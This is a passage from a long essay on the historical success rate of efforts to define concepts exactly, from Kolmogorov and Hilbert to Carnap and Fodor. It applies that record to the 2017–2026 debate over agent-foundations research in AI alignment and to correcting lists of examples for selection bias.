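| Probability (Kolmogorov) | 2015 | Mathematical | What a probability means, and which ones to start with |
| Perfect chess (Shannon) | 2015 | Mathematical | How to play well in a limited time |
| Infinity (Cantor) | 2018 | Mathematical | The idea that a whole is always larger than its parts |
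| Electromagnetism (Faraday, Maxwell) | 2018 | Physical | A mechanical explanation of the fields |
| Calculus (Archimedes, Cauchy) | 2018 | Mathematical | Infinitely small quantities |
| Mechanics (Lagrange, Hamilton) | 2018 | Physical | Friction, which needs extra terms |
| Complex numbers | 2018 | Mathematical | A useful sense in which one number is larger than another |
| Foundations of mathematics | 2018 | Mathematical | A method for deciding every question |
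| Mutual information (Shannon) | 2022 | Mathematical | What a message is about |

Nine of the 13 concepts cited as successes are mathematical, three are physical and only one, superrationality, is intentional. Superrationality became exact only when researchers replaced the players' reasoning with computer code.

Kolmogorov's probability axioms don't specify what makes a number someone's degree of belief, which was the difficult question in section 7. They apply equally well to areas on a map, where each region has some share of the total. The case for also counting probability as intentional is that Soares described Kolmogorov's work as formalizing how people manage uncertainty.

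Most of the omissions did little harm. Mathematicians, for example, can manage without ranking complex numbers by size. The last omission, meaning, matters more for concepts about minds. Shannon set it aside because engineers can transmit a message without knowing what it is about. When Dretske later tried to explain meaning in terms of information, he could not find a satisfactory account of error.

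Soares also listed successes of MIRI's own, including logical induction and timeless decision theory, a theory of rational choice. These are closer to the concepts that alignment researchers want, but he said only that MIRI had some history of success, "according to me, at least". He called logical induction a hint about how reasoning with mathematical probabilities works, not a full answer. None of this work yet meets section 1's test for "adopted", so it is weak evidence about whether such attempts succeed. Wentworth's list of concepts that still need exact definitions includes optimization, goals and world models.

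### Failures within the list

The texts cite almost only successes, but they make some concessions. Muehlhauser wrote in 2013 that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but seem much less skilled at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out". His example was Solomonoff induction. Some very sophisticated thinkers had said it solved the problem of induction, but he thought it fell short for subtle reasons. In 2015 Soares described one limitation, which is serious for anyone who wants a machine to make diamonds. Each of Solomonoff's hypotheses is a program that predicts observations, and nothing in the method identifies which part of the program, if any, represents a carbon atom.

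Wentworth likewise called finding such definitions a rare skill. Soares wrote in 2018 that most of MIRI's staff did not expect a solution to alignment to be nearly as compact as calculus or Maxwell's equations.

Soares also pointed out that people had tried to formalize probability for hundreds of years and kept running into paradoxes. A well-known one, which the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889, asks us to draw a line at random across a circle, from edge to edge. How likely is the line to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle? The answer depends on how we draw it:

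- If we choose both ends of the line at random on the edge, the probability is 1/3.
- If we choose a random point on a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, the probability is 1/2.
- If we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, the probability is 1/4.

Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms require anyone who uses probabilities to specify the possible outcomes and assign numbers to sets of them. The numbers can't be negative, the whole set of outcomes gets 1, and the probability that one of several incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. In this framework Bertrand's puzzle is three different questions, each with its own answer, so there is no contradiction. The axioms don't determine which question "at random" refers to.

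Under the rule in section 1, this whole history counts as one success. It is a good reason for optimism about stalled concepts, since an observer in 1900 might have graded probability as stalled too.

The foundations of mathematics are a more mixed case. In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert hoped to express all of mathematics in a formal system of axioms and mechanical rules, and to prove by elementary methods that the system would never produce a contradiction. He also wanted a procedure that would determine whether any given formula follows from the axioms. In 1931 Gödel proved that any consistent system of this kind that includes basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements undecided and can't prove its own consistency. In 1936 Church and Turing proved that no such decision procedure exists, even for first-order logic.

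Proving that no procedure exists first required an exact definition of a procedure. The formal definition of computation, which Soares cites as an example, therefore came partly from the failure of Hilbert's programme.

De Mol (2016), in *Formalism. The Success(es) of a Failure*, tells a similar story about the American logician Emil Post. In 1920 Post set out to find a single method for deciding every question in *Principia Mathematica*, a system meant to cover all existing mathematics. He simplified the problem until he was studying rules for rewriting strings of symbols. In one of these "tag systems", we look at the first digit of a string of 0s and 1s, add 00 to the end if that digit is 0 or 1101 if it is 1, and then delete the first three digits. If we start with 110111010000, the same string comes back after four steps. Post wanted a method for predicting whether a string would eventually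 disappear under rules like these.

Post found a general method for the simplest class of systems, but could not find one for slightly more complicated systems. After nine months of work on tag systems, he began to suspect that no such method existed, and he reversed his programme. De Mol argues that Post had to formalize mathematics in this way before he could discover the limits of formalization.

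Hilbert's programme partly succeeded. Logicians adopted its exact concepts of proof and formal system, but its main goals turned out to be impossible. The failed definitions in earlier sections rarely produced anything as useful. Church's proof about verifiability, for example, didn't lead to a better concept.

### Why these authors thought philosophers had failed

None of the four texts mentions the verifiability criterion, Hempel's definitions or the analysis of knowledge. But Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, discussed some of these failures elsewhere. In 2008 Yudkowsky rejected the idea that untestable claims are meaningless. His example was the claim that a chocolate cake appears in the centre of the Sun and vanishes a second later, which we can understand even though nobody could check it. However, he and Muehlhauser mostly criticized how philosophers work.

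In *Concepts Don't Work That Way* (2011), Muehlhauser described the long series of repairs that followed Gettier's paper, and wrote that philosophers had failed for over a century to produce one successful, non-trivial conceptual analysis. He blamed the search for necessary and sufficient conditions, because the brain doesn't store concepts that way. In a 1978 experiment by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, people judged twice, at different times, whether things belonged to a category, such as whether an olive is a fruit. They changed their answers on 22% of borderline cases but under 3% of clear ones. In other experiments, people took longer to confirm that a chicken is a bird than that a robin is.

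A reader replied that children learn to recognize circles from examples, yet we can still define a circle exactly as the points in a plane at a fixed distance from a centre. The objection is strong because nobody's brain stores probability as Kolmogorov's axioms either, so the fuzziness of everyday concepts doesn't explain why some exact definitions succeed and others fail. Muehlhauser allowed that exact definitions can be useful when people stipulate them. But Ayer and Hempel were already proposing stipulated definitions, and theirs failed because of logical proofs, not disagreements about borderline cases.

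Muehlhauser gave further reasons in *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline* (2011). He thought philosophers paid too much attention to earlier philosophers, knew too little cognitive science and AI, and found it easier to publish on established topics. He dismissed Gettier's cases as "a confused set of non-problems". But he noted that Pearl's work built on philosophers' earlier accounts of causation, so their unfinished theories were sometimes useful to the people who succeeded.

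Yudkowsky's view appears in *Executable philosophy*, a page on Arbital, a website he helped to create. He wanted philosophical ideas that programmers could use within years or decades. He thought that academic philosophers had an incentive to keep disputes going, because each dispute produces more publications, and that they often failed to notice when a definition brought them no closer to a working program. For example, someone could write 20 pages explaining "good" chess moves as those "better" than others without getting any closer to a program that plays chess.

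This is a useful test for circular definitions, but a definition can pass it and still be inadequate. For example, a computer can easily calculate Carnap's degrees of confirmation, but that did not solve the problem of "grue". Yet no program can exactly calculate the probabilities in Solomonoff induction, which Muehlhauser counted as a success.

Two of the people on the list of successes also worked on concepts that resisted formal definition. Church helped to make computation exact, then tried for years to specify when two sentences express the same belief, and each of his criteria had problems. Pearl's causal graphs became standard, but the definition of actual causation he developed with Halpern needed repeated revision. Neither man lacked mathematical skill, so the difference probably had more to do with the concepts. This suggests that philosophers' failures may not be due mainly to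 poor methods or incentives, and so may be evidence about what mathematicians and computer scientists can achieve.

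## The dispute over what the successes show, 2017 to 2026

People who agree that many definitions fail can still disagree about what this means for agent foundations, the search for a mathematical theory of agents that would help make AI safe. Funders and researchers have argued about agent foundations since 2017, mostly in online posts and comments. They debate which successes agency resembles and whether a few great successes are enough reason to try to formalize it, but rarely mention the failed definitions of meaning, confirmation or knowledge.

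### Dewey's assessment

In 2017 Daniel Dewey led the technical AI safety work of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that had funded MIRI. He accepted much of the historical argument. He wrote that research starting from a sense of deep confusion has an "outstanding track record", and cited Faraday and Maxwell, Einstein, Turing and the game theorist John Nash. He also agreed with MIRI that existing theories of rational agents were unsatisfying.

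Dewey's doubts came from a narrower set of cases. MIRI wanted axioms that would completely describe how an AI system should reason and decide. Dewey looked for cases where such axioms had helped anyone explain, predict or fix a problem in an AI system, or design one without the problem, and found none. One of the closest candidates was AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts its observations by Solomonoff induction and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI inspired their work, but nobody seemed to have applied it to a real system.

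Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it mostly combined ideas that the field already used. He thought Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better examples of useful theory. Shannon's chess method is a good answer to Dewey, since it completely describes a perfect player and helped people build real ones. But the rules of chess define winning, so Shannon never had to work out what a goal is.

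Dewey gave rough probabilities for several claims:

- 25% that MIRI's kind of theory would apply to advanced AI systems;
- 20% that a mature version would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research;
- 75% that other research was more promising, especially training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of; and
- 10% that a mature version would significantly help if people also did a reasonable amount of this other research.

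He based his decisions on the last number. The drop from 20% to 10% reflects the alternatives, not whether anyone can formalize agency, so the 10% is not his estimate of how often such attempts succeed.

Dewey also relied on expert opinion. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student had reviewed five of MIRI's papers, and Open Philanthropy tentatively concluded from the reviews that the research had little potential compared with other safety work. But Dewey noticed a problem with this evidence. Few professional philosophers supported MIRI's work on decision theory, which he thought was a very significant step forward in philosophy. He attributed their lack of support to social dynamics and poor communication, but doubted that these explained the computer scientists' lack of interest too.

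### Momentum and fitness

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in a short equation and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but they can't write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and its environment.

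Ngo thought intelligence was probably more like fitness, because human minds and neural networks are both messy. History made him fairly optimistic about using mathematics to describe things in general, but he thought the chances were lower for intelligent thought, while the people he disagreed with thought they were higher. He used the track record the right way, by starting from the general rate and then asking how the new case differs.

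A reader answered with a story about two groups of early astronomers. One group insists that planets move in circles, the simplest shapes. The other says that nature is too complicated for any simple rule. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors will discover how planets move. Ngo replied that planets happen to be easy to formalize. If the two groups were instead studying what makes people happy or start-ups succeed, the first might spend years on elegant equations with unjustified assumptions, while the second learned from experiments.

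Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, agreed that a theory of rationality would probably be more like fitness than electromagnetism, but didn't see why this should matter so much. Biologists have a very useful mathematical theory of how traits spread, even though its models assume that generations never overlap and that animals mate at random. For example, suppose half the beetles in a forest are brown and half are green, and brown beetles leave 1.1 offspring for every one that green beetles leave. The share of brown beetles in the next generation is

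(0.5 × 1.1) ÷ (0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 52.4%.

Demski is right that this is worth having, but someone has to measure the 1.1 first, and the equation doesn't explain what makes brown beetles fitter. A theory of agency like this would take an agent's goals as given and work out what follows from them, much as Hintikka's logic does with knowledge. It would help someone who already knew what an AI system was aiming for, but alignment researchers also need to find that out.

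### Less confusion and a precise theory

It is easy to run together the hope of becoming less confused about agency and the hope of finding an exact theory of it. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separated four arguments for this research:

- Incidental utility: the research teaches us something useful about AI safety, whether or not it is the best research to do.
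- Deconfusion: we can't align advanced AI while we are this confused about agency, and becoming less confused will help even if nobody finds a precise theory.
- Precise specification: we can find a theory exact enough to build an advanced AI whose reasoning we understand.
- Prediction: we can find a theory exact enough to tell roughly what *any* agent will do, including a neural network that nobody understands.

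Precise specification requires a theory that lets us satisfactorily understand and predict what at least one advanced AI system will do, while prediction requires a theory that lets us do this for all of them. Wentworth has said that he is working towards prediction. He compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict things about large systems that they could never calculate in practice from the laws governing each particle.

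The failures in sections 2 to 8 count mainly against the existence of a precise theory and are compatible with deconfusion. Hempel never found a criterion of meaning, but he learned from the attempts that observation tests whole theories rather than single sentences. His triviality proof about confirmation led Carnap to distinguish two ideas that people had mixed up. Demski seems to see his own work this way. In a comment that Rice and Manheim quote, he doubts that there is "a true rationality out there in the world" and says he works on agent foundations because he is still confused.

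However, deconfusion without a precise theory may not be much use to engineers. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that there are too many steps between an imprecise theory and a working system, and that each step adds an assumption that could be wrong. His objection has some historical support, since Hempel's lesson changed how philosophers thought about evidence, but scientists went on testing their theories much as before.

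Formal definitions have also worked better for specification than for prediction. The theory behind the belief-desire-intention programs in section 8 was good enough to use because programmers wrote the goals in themselves. Work on definitions that would find goals in an arbitrary system has stalled. Unfortunately, developers now train their most capable systems instead of writing goals into them, so this second, harder kind of theory would help them most.

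Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who trained in theoretical computer science, warned in 2021 that researchers often formalize too early. They feel uncomfortable with a vague idea, so they quickly write down a definition and study that, without checking thoroughly that it fits the idea. He admitted doing this with goal-directedness until Wentworth pointed it out. He also warned against judging a definition by its elegance or generality, because favoring these qualities, as mathematicians do, may make the definition less accurate. Wentworth advised starting with at least three very different uses of a concept, formalizing it for each, and then trying to unify the results.

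This is good advice, and it is close to Carnap's complaint that people skip the step of clarifying the explicandum. But a premature definition can still be informative if people treat it as something to test. Church could prove that Ayer's criterion admitted almost everything only because Ayer had stated it exactly.

### The 2025 argument over base rates

The selection problem came up directly in the comments on Alex Altair's post *Agent foundations* (2025). The post describes the field as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Agents exist in the real world, but the methods for studying them are almost entirely mathematical. Altair compared this to the theory of computation, where people who have the idea of a computing machine can work out a great deal about what such machines can do without experiments.

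An anonymous commenter replied that there is "a huge selection effect". People hear about the pure mathematics that later turned out to be useful, but most pure mathematics never will be. Stories about Einstein trusting an elegant theory before anyone had tested it are memorable because they are unusual. They also come from physics, which may be nothing like the study of agents. Computation might be a one-off too. The commenter concluded that attempts to do difficult science without regular checks against observation "almost universally fail".

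Another commenter, aysja, answered with a list of ideas that came largely from thinking:

- Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity;
- Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity;
- Leo Szilard's explanation of why an intelligent being could not break the second law of thermodynamics by sorting molecules;
- Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that genes would turn out to be a crystal without a repeating pattern; and
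- logic, information theory and Turing machines.

Aysja agreed that there were selection effects, but pointed out that most experiments also lead nowhere, and nobody concludes that experimental science is doomed. Aysja added that base rates leave out how valuable the successes are. The anonymous commenter replied that an experiment succeeds when it eliminates a bad theory, while someone who can't think of a relevant experiment has no way to find out that a theory is wrong.

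The list refutes the idea that thinking without new experiments almost never produces anything important. It doesn't show how often such thinking works, because aysja chose the cases knowing how they had turned out. The anonymous commenter didn't count cases either. Several examples also support both sides. For example, Schrödinger reasoned his way to his prediction, but chemists and physicists had to find the structure of DNA before anyone knew he was right.

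Altair answered that not running experiments is different from ignoring reality. After a little over three years of work, no theory yet made claims strong enough to test, but the aim was to produce one that did. That is reasonable for an early stage, but Carnap could have said the same about confirmation for much longer than three years.

Commenters also disputed why Turing had defined computation. Altair had written that Turing wanted to understand computation in order to build better computers. One reader doubted this and thought Turing's practical work on computers had grown out of his theory. Another recalled that Turing designed the theory to answer Hilbert's question about a decision procedure, a problem in pure mathematics. Altair admitted to being unsure of the history. Hilbert's question matters for the comparison with agency because it was definite, so Turing could tell when his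 definition was good enough. Church had defined computation very differently, and the two definitions turned out to cover exactly the same functions. Nobody has asked an equally definite question about agency, and the rival definitions of agency disagree about simple cases (section 8).

Mateusz Bagiński suggested that agency might belong with complex systems rather than with computation. Researchers who study complex systems can prove some things, but they often have to observe a pattern before they can explain it. For example, biologists found by measurement that an animal's energy use grows roughly with the 3/4 power of its mass, so an animal 16 times as heavy uses only about 8 times as much. Decades later, the physicist Geoffrey West and colleagues derived this from the way blood vessels and other supply networks branch. Bagiński thought that nobody yet knows which group agency belongs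 to. This seems right, and it is why neither side could settle the dispute by citing a base rate.

Ngo also joined the discussion, and said he now held a view very close to the one he had criticized in 2018. He thought researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. He didn't explain there what had changed his mind, so his reversal shows that the question is open more than it supports either answer.

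### Confusing or only complicated

Most of these arguments assume that people are deeply confused about agency. Cole Wyeth (2026), in *We are confused about agency*, is about 65% confident that this description is wrong. Decision theory, economics, statistics and computer science already share powerful concepts, and agency may simply be intricate, as life is. Living things share a genetic code and the constraints of physics, but they work in many ways, and biologists don't expect one equation to cover them all.

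One commenter compared the situation to physics before Einstein, arguing that the standard theory, in which an agent maximizes expected utility, has so many anomalies that there is probably a much better theory to find. Wyeth answered that the standard theory works well for ideal agents, and that there is no reason to expect an equally clean one for agents with limited time and memory. Another commenter argued that a theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as those limits disappear, just as relativity gives Newton's results at low speeds. This requirement is sensible, but as Wyeth pointed out, it only describes what a clean theory would be like if there were one.

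A better objection is that people can't easily tell when they lack a concept. After Carl Linnaeus classified plants and animals in the 18th century, a biologist might have thought that the main confusion had been resolved, without knowing that he was missing the concept of natural selection. Someone who now finds the existing theories of agency fairly complete could be in the same position.

But the example of biology also supports Wyeth's view. Darwin made people much less confused about life without defining it, and biologists still have no agreed definition of "life". If agency is similar, the important discoveries may not look like a definition of "agent". Wyeth recommends working on narrower questions, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it.

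*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, an unfinished post, starts from a gloomier view, that none of the field's progress makes its goal feel any closer. But it also points out that people usually abandon such a goal because they fail, without ever showing that it is impossible. Kant tried to do better with proofs of God's existence. He listed every level at which one could define God and argued that no definition had enough content for a proof. The post suggests doing the same for agency, and it uses computation to illustrate the levels:

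1. what an ideal machine could compute with unlimited time;
2. how the difficulty of a problem grows with its size;
3. which problems anyone could feasibly solve in our universe; and
4. what a physical computer does.

A result like this would be very valuable, as the proofs that ended Hilbert's programme were. But nobody has yet produced the list of levels for agency or an argument that it is complete.

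A common compromise is that agent foundations could succeed with more empirical grounding. Some people reject this as meaningless. They argue that a theory of agency, if one is possible, will be a self-contained body of concepts and proofs, like the theory of computation, and won't need experiments. If one isn't possible, they say, researchers should run experiments on something else. This argument overlooks how people choose what to prove things about. Euclid's theorems don't depend on measurements, but it took measurements to discover that space isn't exactly Euclidean. Similarly, experiments on AI systems can't refute a theorem about agents, but they can show that it doesn't apply to the systems people are worried about.

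### Three defences of the list

The simplest defence of citing only successes is that they are meant to show that success is possible. As section 9 noted, this works for Wentworth's example of mutual information but not for Soares's claim of a good track record. Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that some confusing concepts have become exact, however, and deciding whether to attempt another also requires knowing how often such attempts succeed, which successes alone cannot show.

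Aysja's point about value is stronger. If a success is worth 200 times the cost of an attempt, it makes sense to keep trying even when only 1% of attempts succeed. Soares gave a reason to think the stakes are high when he compared early mistakes in AI design to a 1970s decision about how the C language stores text, which still causes security flaws. Dewey reasoned similarly. His 10% was enough for him to want to fund some of this research, partly because few other people would, but not to recommend expanding it.

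Even so, this defence needs a success rate, because people have to compare the research with other things they could do. Timing also matters. Mathematicians lost little by taking centuries to make probability exact, but an exact definition of "goal" would be much less useful if it arrived after people had built dangerous AI. Failure could also do more harm than wasting time, because a definition that wrongly implied that a system had no goals might reassure people who ought to be worried. Wei Dai stopped working on decision theory partly because he thought the results might make AI more capable before anyone could make it safe.

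The last defence is that philosophers failed for reasons that don't apply to alignment researchers. One version is that philosophers were looking for exact analyses of ordinary words, which nobody needs. This is largely true of knowledge, and alignment researchers who are willing to depart from ordinary usage can ignore many counterexamples like Gettier's. But it doesn't explain the failure to define verifiability, confirmation or closeness to truth, where people were already proposing new definitions. Alignment researchers also have less freedom to depart from usage than zoologists had when they redefined "fish", because their definition of a goal has to cover what people fear.

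The other version is that philosophers' methods and incentives are to blame. Dewey's opinion of MIRI's decision theory is some evidence for this, because it suggests outsiders can make progress that a profession overlooks. However, he relied mostly on conversations with very few philosophers. Church and Pearl are evidence against it, because they had excellent methods and still struggled with belief and actual causation. The AI researchers who have tried to define intention and agency since 2018 haven't settled on definitions either, but they have had much less time than the philosophers.

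Alignment researchers have one advantage that philosophers never had. They can look inside an AI system, change one part of it and run it again as often as they like, which nobody could do with Gettier's Smith or Davidson's climber. This is probably the best reason to expect a different result. It is a reason to run experiments, though, and Altair found it hard to think of any relevant ones.

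## Estimating a fairer success rate

Neither side in that dispute had counted how often people succeed in making a concept exact. Counting the attempts that come to mind would not help much, because people remember successes and failures at different rates, which can completely change the estimated success rate.

### How selection distorts a list

Suppose that a share *s* of all attempts succeed, and that people remember a success with probability *a* and a failure with probability *b*. Successes then make up this share of the attempts they remember:

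*sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*).

If 100 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and people remember 90% of the successes and 5% of the failures, they remember 90 successes and 45 failures. Two thirds of the attempts they remember succeeded, although the true success rate is 10%.

Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters. Here it is 18, and it multiplies the odds of success, turning 1 to 9 into 2 to 1. Dividing the odds among remembered attempts by this ratio gives the true odds, but measuring the ratio requires finding the failures that people forgot. If two thirds of the remembered attempts succeeded, the true success rate is 67% for a ratio of 1, 10% for a ratio of 18, and about 2% for a ratio of 100.

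If people remember no failures, every attempt on their list is a success, whatever the true rate. The 13 concepts in section 9 are close to such a list, because the people who cited them were looking for successes. The list would look the same whether there had been 20 attempts or 2,000.

### Solved questions leave philosophy

A list of philosophy's failures has the opposite bias, because people often stop counting a solved problem as philosophy. Russell wrote in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) that once definite knowledge about a subject becomes possible, people stop calling it philosophy and treat it as a separate science. Newton still called his book on physics *Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy*, and psychology had separated from philosophy not long before Russell wrote.

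The same formula shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 philosophical projects succeed, but people later credit four fifths of the successes to other fields. If people remember the other 60 successes and 90% of the 700 failures, or 630, philosophers seem to succeed about 9% of the time, when the true rate is 30%.

For example, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines worked on causal graphs in a philosophy department, but epidemiologists who use the graphs today probably think of them as statistics. The cases in sections 2 to 8 have the same bias. Most are well known because they resisted definition, and successes such as causal graphs appear mainly for comparison.

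David Chalmers, who helped to run the surveys of philosophers in section 3, calls this process disciplinary speciation. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), he accepts that it explains part of philosophy's poor record, but points out that the new fields often leave the original question behind. Psychologists have not settled how the mind is related to the body, for example, nor have linguists settled the deepest questions about meaning. Speciation also doesn't explain why some questions left philosophy and others stayed, unless it was just luck. Alignment researchers can therefore take only limited comfort from speciation. Economists, logicians and computer scientists have all borrowed the concept of belief and done useful work with it without saying what a belief is.

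### Everyday words

The lowest estimate of the success rate comes from Jerry Fodor, whose theory of mental content appeared in section 7. He was attacking what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) calls the classical theory, which holds that most words express concepts built from simpler ones, as "bachelor" is supposedly built from "unmarried" and "man". Fodor argued in 1998 that there were practically no defensible examples of such definitions. Even if sixty or seventy words had them, he said, the Oxford English Dictionary lists about half a million words. That would be a success rate of roughly one word in 7,000.

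*Against definitions* (Fodor, Garrett and colleagues, 1980) had already argued that psychologists and linguists could do without definitions. For instance, "the sky is blue" implies "the sky is coloured". If this followed from a definition, "blue" would mean "coloured and *F*" for some further condition *F*, but the only condition anyone can suggest is being blue.

Fodor and his co-authors also ran experiments on verbs like "kill", which supposedly means "cause to die". If people have to recover that definition to understand "John killed Mary", the hidden complexity should affect how they process the sentence. The experiments showed no such effect. According to *In defense of definitions* (Pitt, 1999), cognitive scientists came to regard this work as the definitive case against definitions.

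Pitt thinks the tests were flawed and the argument about "blue" shows less than it seems to. The meaning of "blue" might include being coloured even if no list of conditions completes it, so a word can have a structured meaning without a definition. This is a good defence of structured meanings, but it adds few definitions. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) also says few successful definitions have ever been provided.

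However, while Fodor's estimate of one in 7,000 is a reason not to expect much from the conceptual analysis of ordinary words, it is little help in estimating how often people manage to explicate a concept by replacing it with a better one. Fodor was counting words, and nobody has seriously tried to define most of them exactly. He was also asking whether people already have definitions in their heads, which explication doesn't require. Zoologists succeeded with *piscis* without finding out how ordinary speakers defined it.

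### Agreement among philosophers

Chalmers looked at agreement rather than definitions. He argues that philosophers have converged on true answers to their big questions much less than mathematicians and natural scientists have. In the 2009 survey, which asked 30 questions, the only answer with more than 80% support was that there is an external world and we can know about it. On 23 of the questions, the most popular answer had less than 60% support.

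Chalmers thinks the immediate reason is that philosophy has too few premises that everyone has to accept. Mathematicians start from axioms and scientists from observations, but a philosopher who dislikes a conclusion can usually reject a premise without giving up much. Arguments therefore tend to produce more sophisticated versions of the old views. The exceptions are mostly negative results, such as the conclusion that knowledge is not justified true belief.

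This fits the history of definitions well. Church, Kaplan, Tichý and Miller proved that definitions failed, but nobody could prove that a replacement was right. Yet a definition can succeed without such a proof. Mathematicians adopted Kolmogorov's axioms because they were useful, not because an argument forced them to. Widespread disagreement about free will or the existence of God is therefore only weak evidence about attempts to explicate a concept.

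Disagreement among philosophers may also partly reflect their habits. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) observes that philosophers are highly suspicious of taking other experts' findings for granted, and that some people even consider this anti-philosophical. A good definition may therefore fail section 1's test for "adopted" just because philosophers like to argue about definitions.

Stoljar is more optimistic in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*. One of his examples is David Hume's argument that it is irrational to infer from the green emeralds we have seen that all emeralds are green. Stoljar says Hume assumed that a conclusion must follow logically from the evidence. Philosophers now reject that assumption, so he considers Hume's problem solved. His other example is René Descartes's argument that the mind can't be physical. That argument assumed that matter is nothing but extension in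 space, an idea scientists and philosophers later gave up.

Philosophers still argue about induction and consciousness, but Stoljar replies that they are asking new questions about old topics. A historian who shows that the First World War caused the Second has made progress, even though we can then ask what caused the First.

That is a fair account of progress, but it makes success much easier to achieve. By the same standard, philosophers solved a problem when Goodman used "grue" to show that no definition of confirmation can rely on the form of sentences alone. They had learned something important, but they still didn't have a definition. An engineer who wants to know whether an AI system has a dangerous goal can't do much with a proof that someone's definition of "goal" is wrong. Stoljar also chose his two examples. He argues that they are typical because they are central to philosophy,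 but central problems are not a random sample.

### A random sample of scientific ideas

Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about selected examples. Many infer that today's scientific theories will probably turn out false, because so many earlier ones did. They usually cite a list of 12 earlier theories that Larry Laudan published in 1981. It includes phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, and caloric, a fluid that was supposed to be heat. In 2013 Peter Vickers offered a list of 20.

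Mizrahi objects in *Historical Inductions* that neither list is a random sample, because both men were looking for theories that had made successful predictions and then turned out to be false. A few failed theories don't show that most theories fail, just as a few smokers who never get lung cancer don't show that smoking is safe.

Mizrahi therefore drew a random sample in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, first searching a dictionary of chemistry, a dictionary of physics and a companion to the history of science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit". This produced 1,046 entries, and a random number generator picked 40 of them. Scientists still accept 32 of the 40, including electrons, enzymes and covalent bonds. They have abandoned three, including the ether. Mizrahi classified the other five, such as superstrings, as debated.

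Nobody could have chosen convenient examples for this sample, so it is much better evidence than Laudan's list. But it can only be as fair as the books it came from, and people buy a dictionary of chemistry mainly to look up terms that chemists use now. The dictionaries do include phlogiston and caloric, as Mizrahi points out, but those are famous failures. Without the debated cases, the sample contains 32 accepted ideas and three abandoned ones, or 91% accepted. If an accepted idea were ten times as likely as an abandoned one to have an entry, correcting for this would divide the odds by ten and reduce the rate to about 52%.

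A second search has a worse version of the same problem. A random sample of 50 results from physics articles published since 1983 included 42 ideas that physicists still use. Physicists writing in those years had little reason to propose an already abandoned idea such as caloric, so the result would have been similar no matter how many ideas earlier physicists had abandoned.

Random sampling doesn't remove the need to judge outcomes either. Mizrahi listed jumping genes as debated, for example, although biologists have accepted for decades that some stretches of DNA move around the genome. Scientists may also discard an idea they accept today. Wray (2019), in *Discarded Theories*, expects them to discard most theories eventually, because every theory represents only part of the world and scientists' interests change.

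### Where to find a fair list

The best list would be one written before anyone knew the results. David Hilbert did this for mathematics in 1900, when he published 23 unsolved problems. By Chalmers's count in 2014, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Chalmers compares them with the problems in Russell's 1912 book. None of Russell's problems has an answer that all philosophers accept, and almost none comes close.

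Most of Hilbert's problems required proofs, not definitions, but some needed an exact concept. The sixth was to find axioms for parts of physics, beginning with probability and mechanics, and Kolmogorov supplied the ones for probability. The tenth was to find a procedure for deciding whether any given equation of a certain kind has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians eventually proved that no such procedure exists, using the exact concept of a procedure described in section 9.

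Even a list like this is not a random sample. Hilbert wanted problems that were hard but not hopeless, so he probably left out the most confused questions of his time. Russell said he had mostly kept to problems on which he could say something positive, so he may have done the same. Still, the problems on the two lists fared very differently.

Encyclopedias cover many more concepts, and anyone can draw entries from them at random. But the choice of entries depends on how the concepts later fared. Current science dictionaries favour ideas that survived, while an encyclopedia of philosophy has long entries on concepts that people still argue about. An encyclopedia from 1950 would avoid much of this bias, because its editors could not have known which of its concepts would have standard definitions by now.

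One could also count all the projects of one person or school, including those that failed. Sections 2 to 7 describe four of Carnap's: his criteria of meaning, his definitions of analyticity, his theory of confirmation and his account of belief reports. None counts as adopted, though one, the theory of confirmation, counts as adopted for a narrower use. This method is good at finding failures because a philosopher's collected works include the books that nobody uses any more. But one person's projects tend to share assumptions. Three of Carnap's four relied on state-descriptions, for instance, so they are not independent tests of whether such concepts can be made exact.

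Researchers could combine these approaches by drawing entries at random from old editions of several reference works and keeping every concept that somebody later tried to define exactly. They would need to write down their test for success before looking at the results, and ideally have two people apply it separately. If the true rate were about 30%, a sample of 100 independent cases would usually come within 9 percentage points of it, while a sample of 17 could be off by 20. Even the larger sample would miss attempts that people abandoned without publishing.

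Alignment researchers could also list the concepts that Wentworth says still need exact definitions (section 9), record which ones people are working on now, and grade the results in 2040.

### Counting the graded cases

Nobody seems to have done such a study for definitions, but the 17 outcomes graded in sections 2 to 8 can at least show how the calculation would work.

| Line of work | Section | Intentional concept? | Outcome |
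|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | 2 | No | Abandoned |
| Analyticity | 3 | No | Stalled |
| Confirmation | 4 | No | Adopted for a narrower use |
| Closeness to truth | 4 | No | Stalled |
| Explanation | 5 | No | Stalled |
| Causal graphs | 5 | No | Adopted |
| Actual causation | 5 | No | Stalled |
| Analysis of knowledge | 6 | Yes | Stalled |
| Epistemic logic | 6 | Yes | Adopted for a narrower use |
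| Belief reports | 7 | Yes | Stalled |
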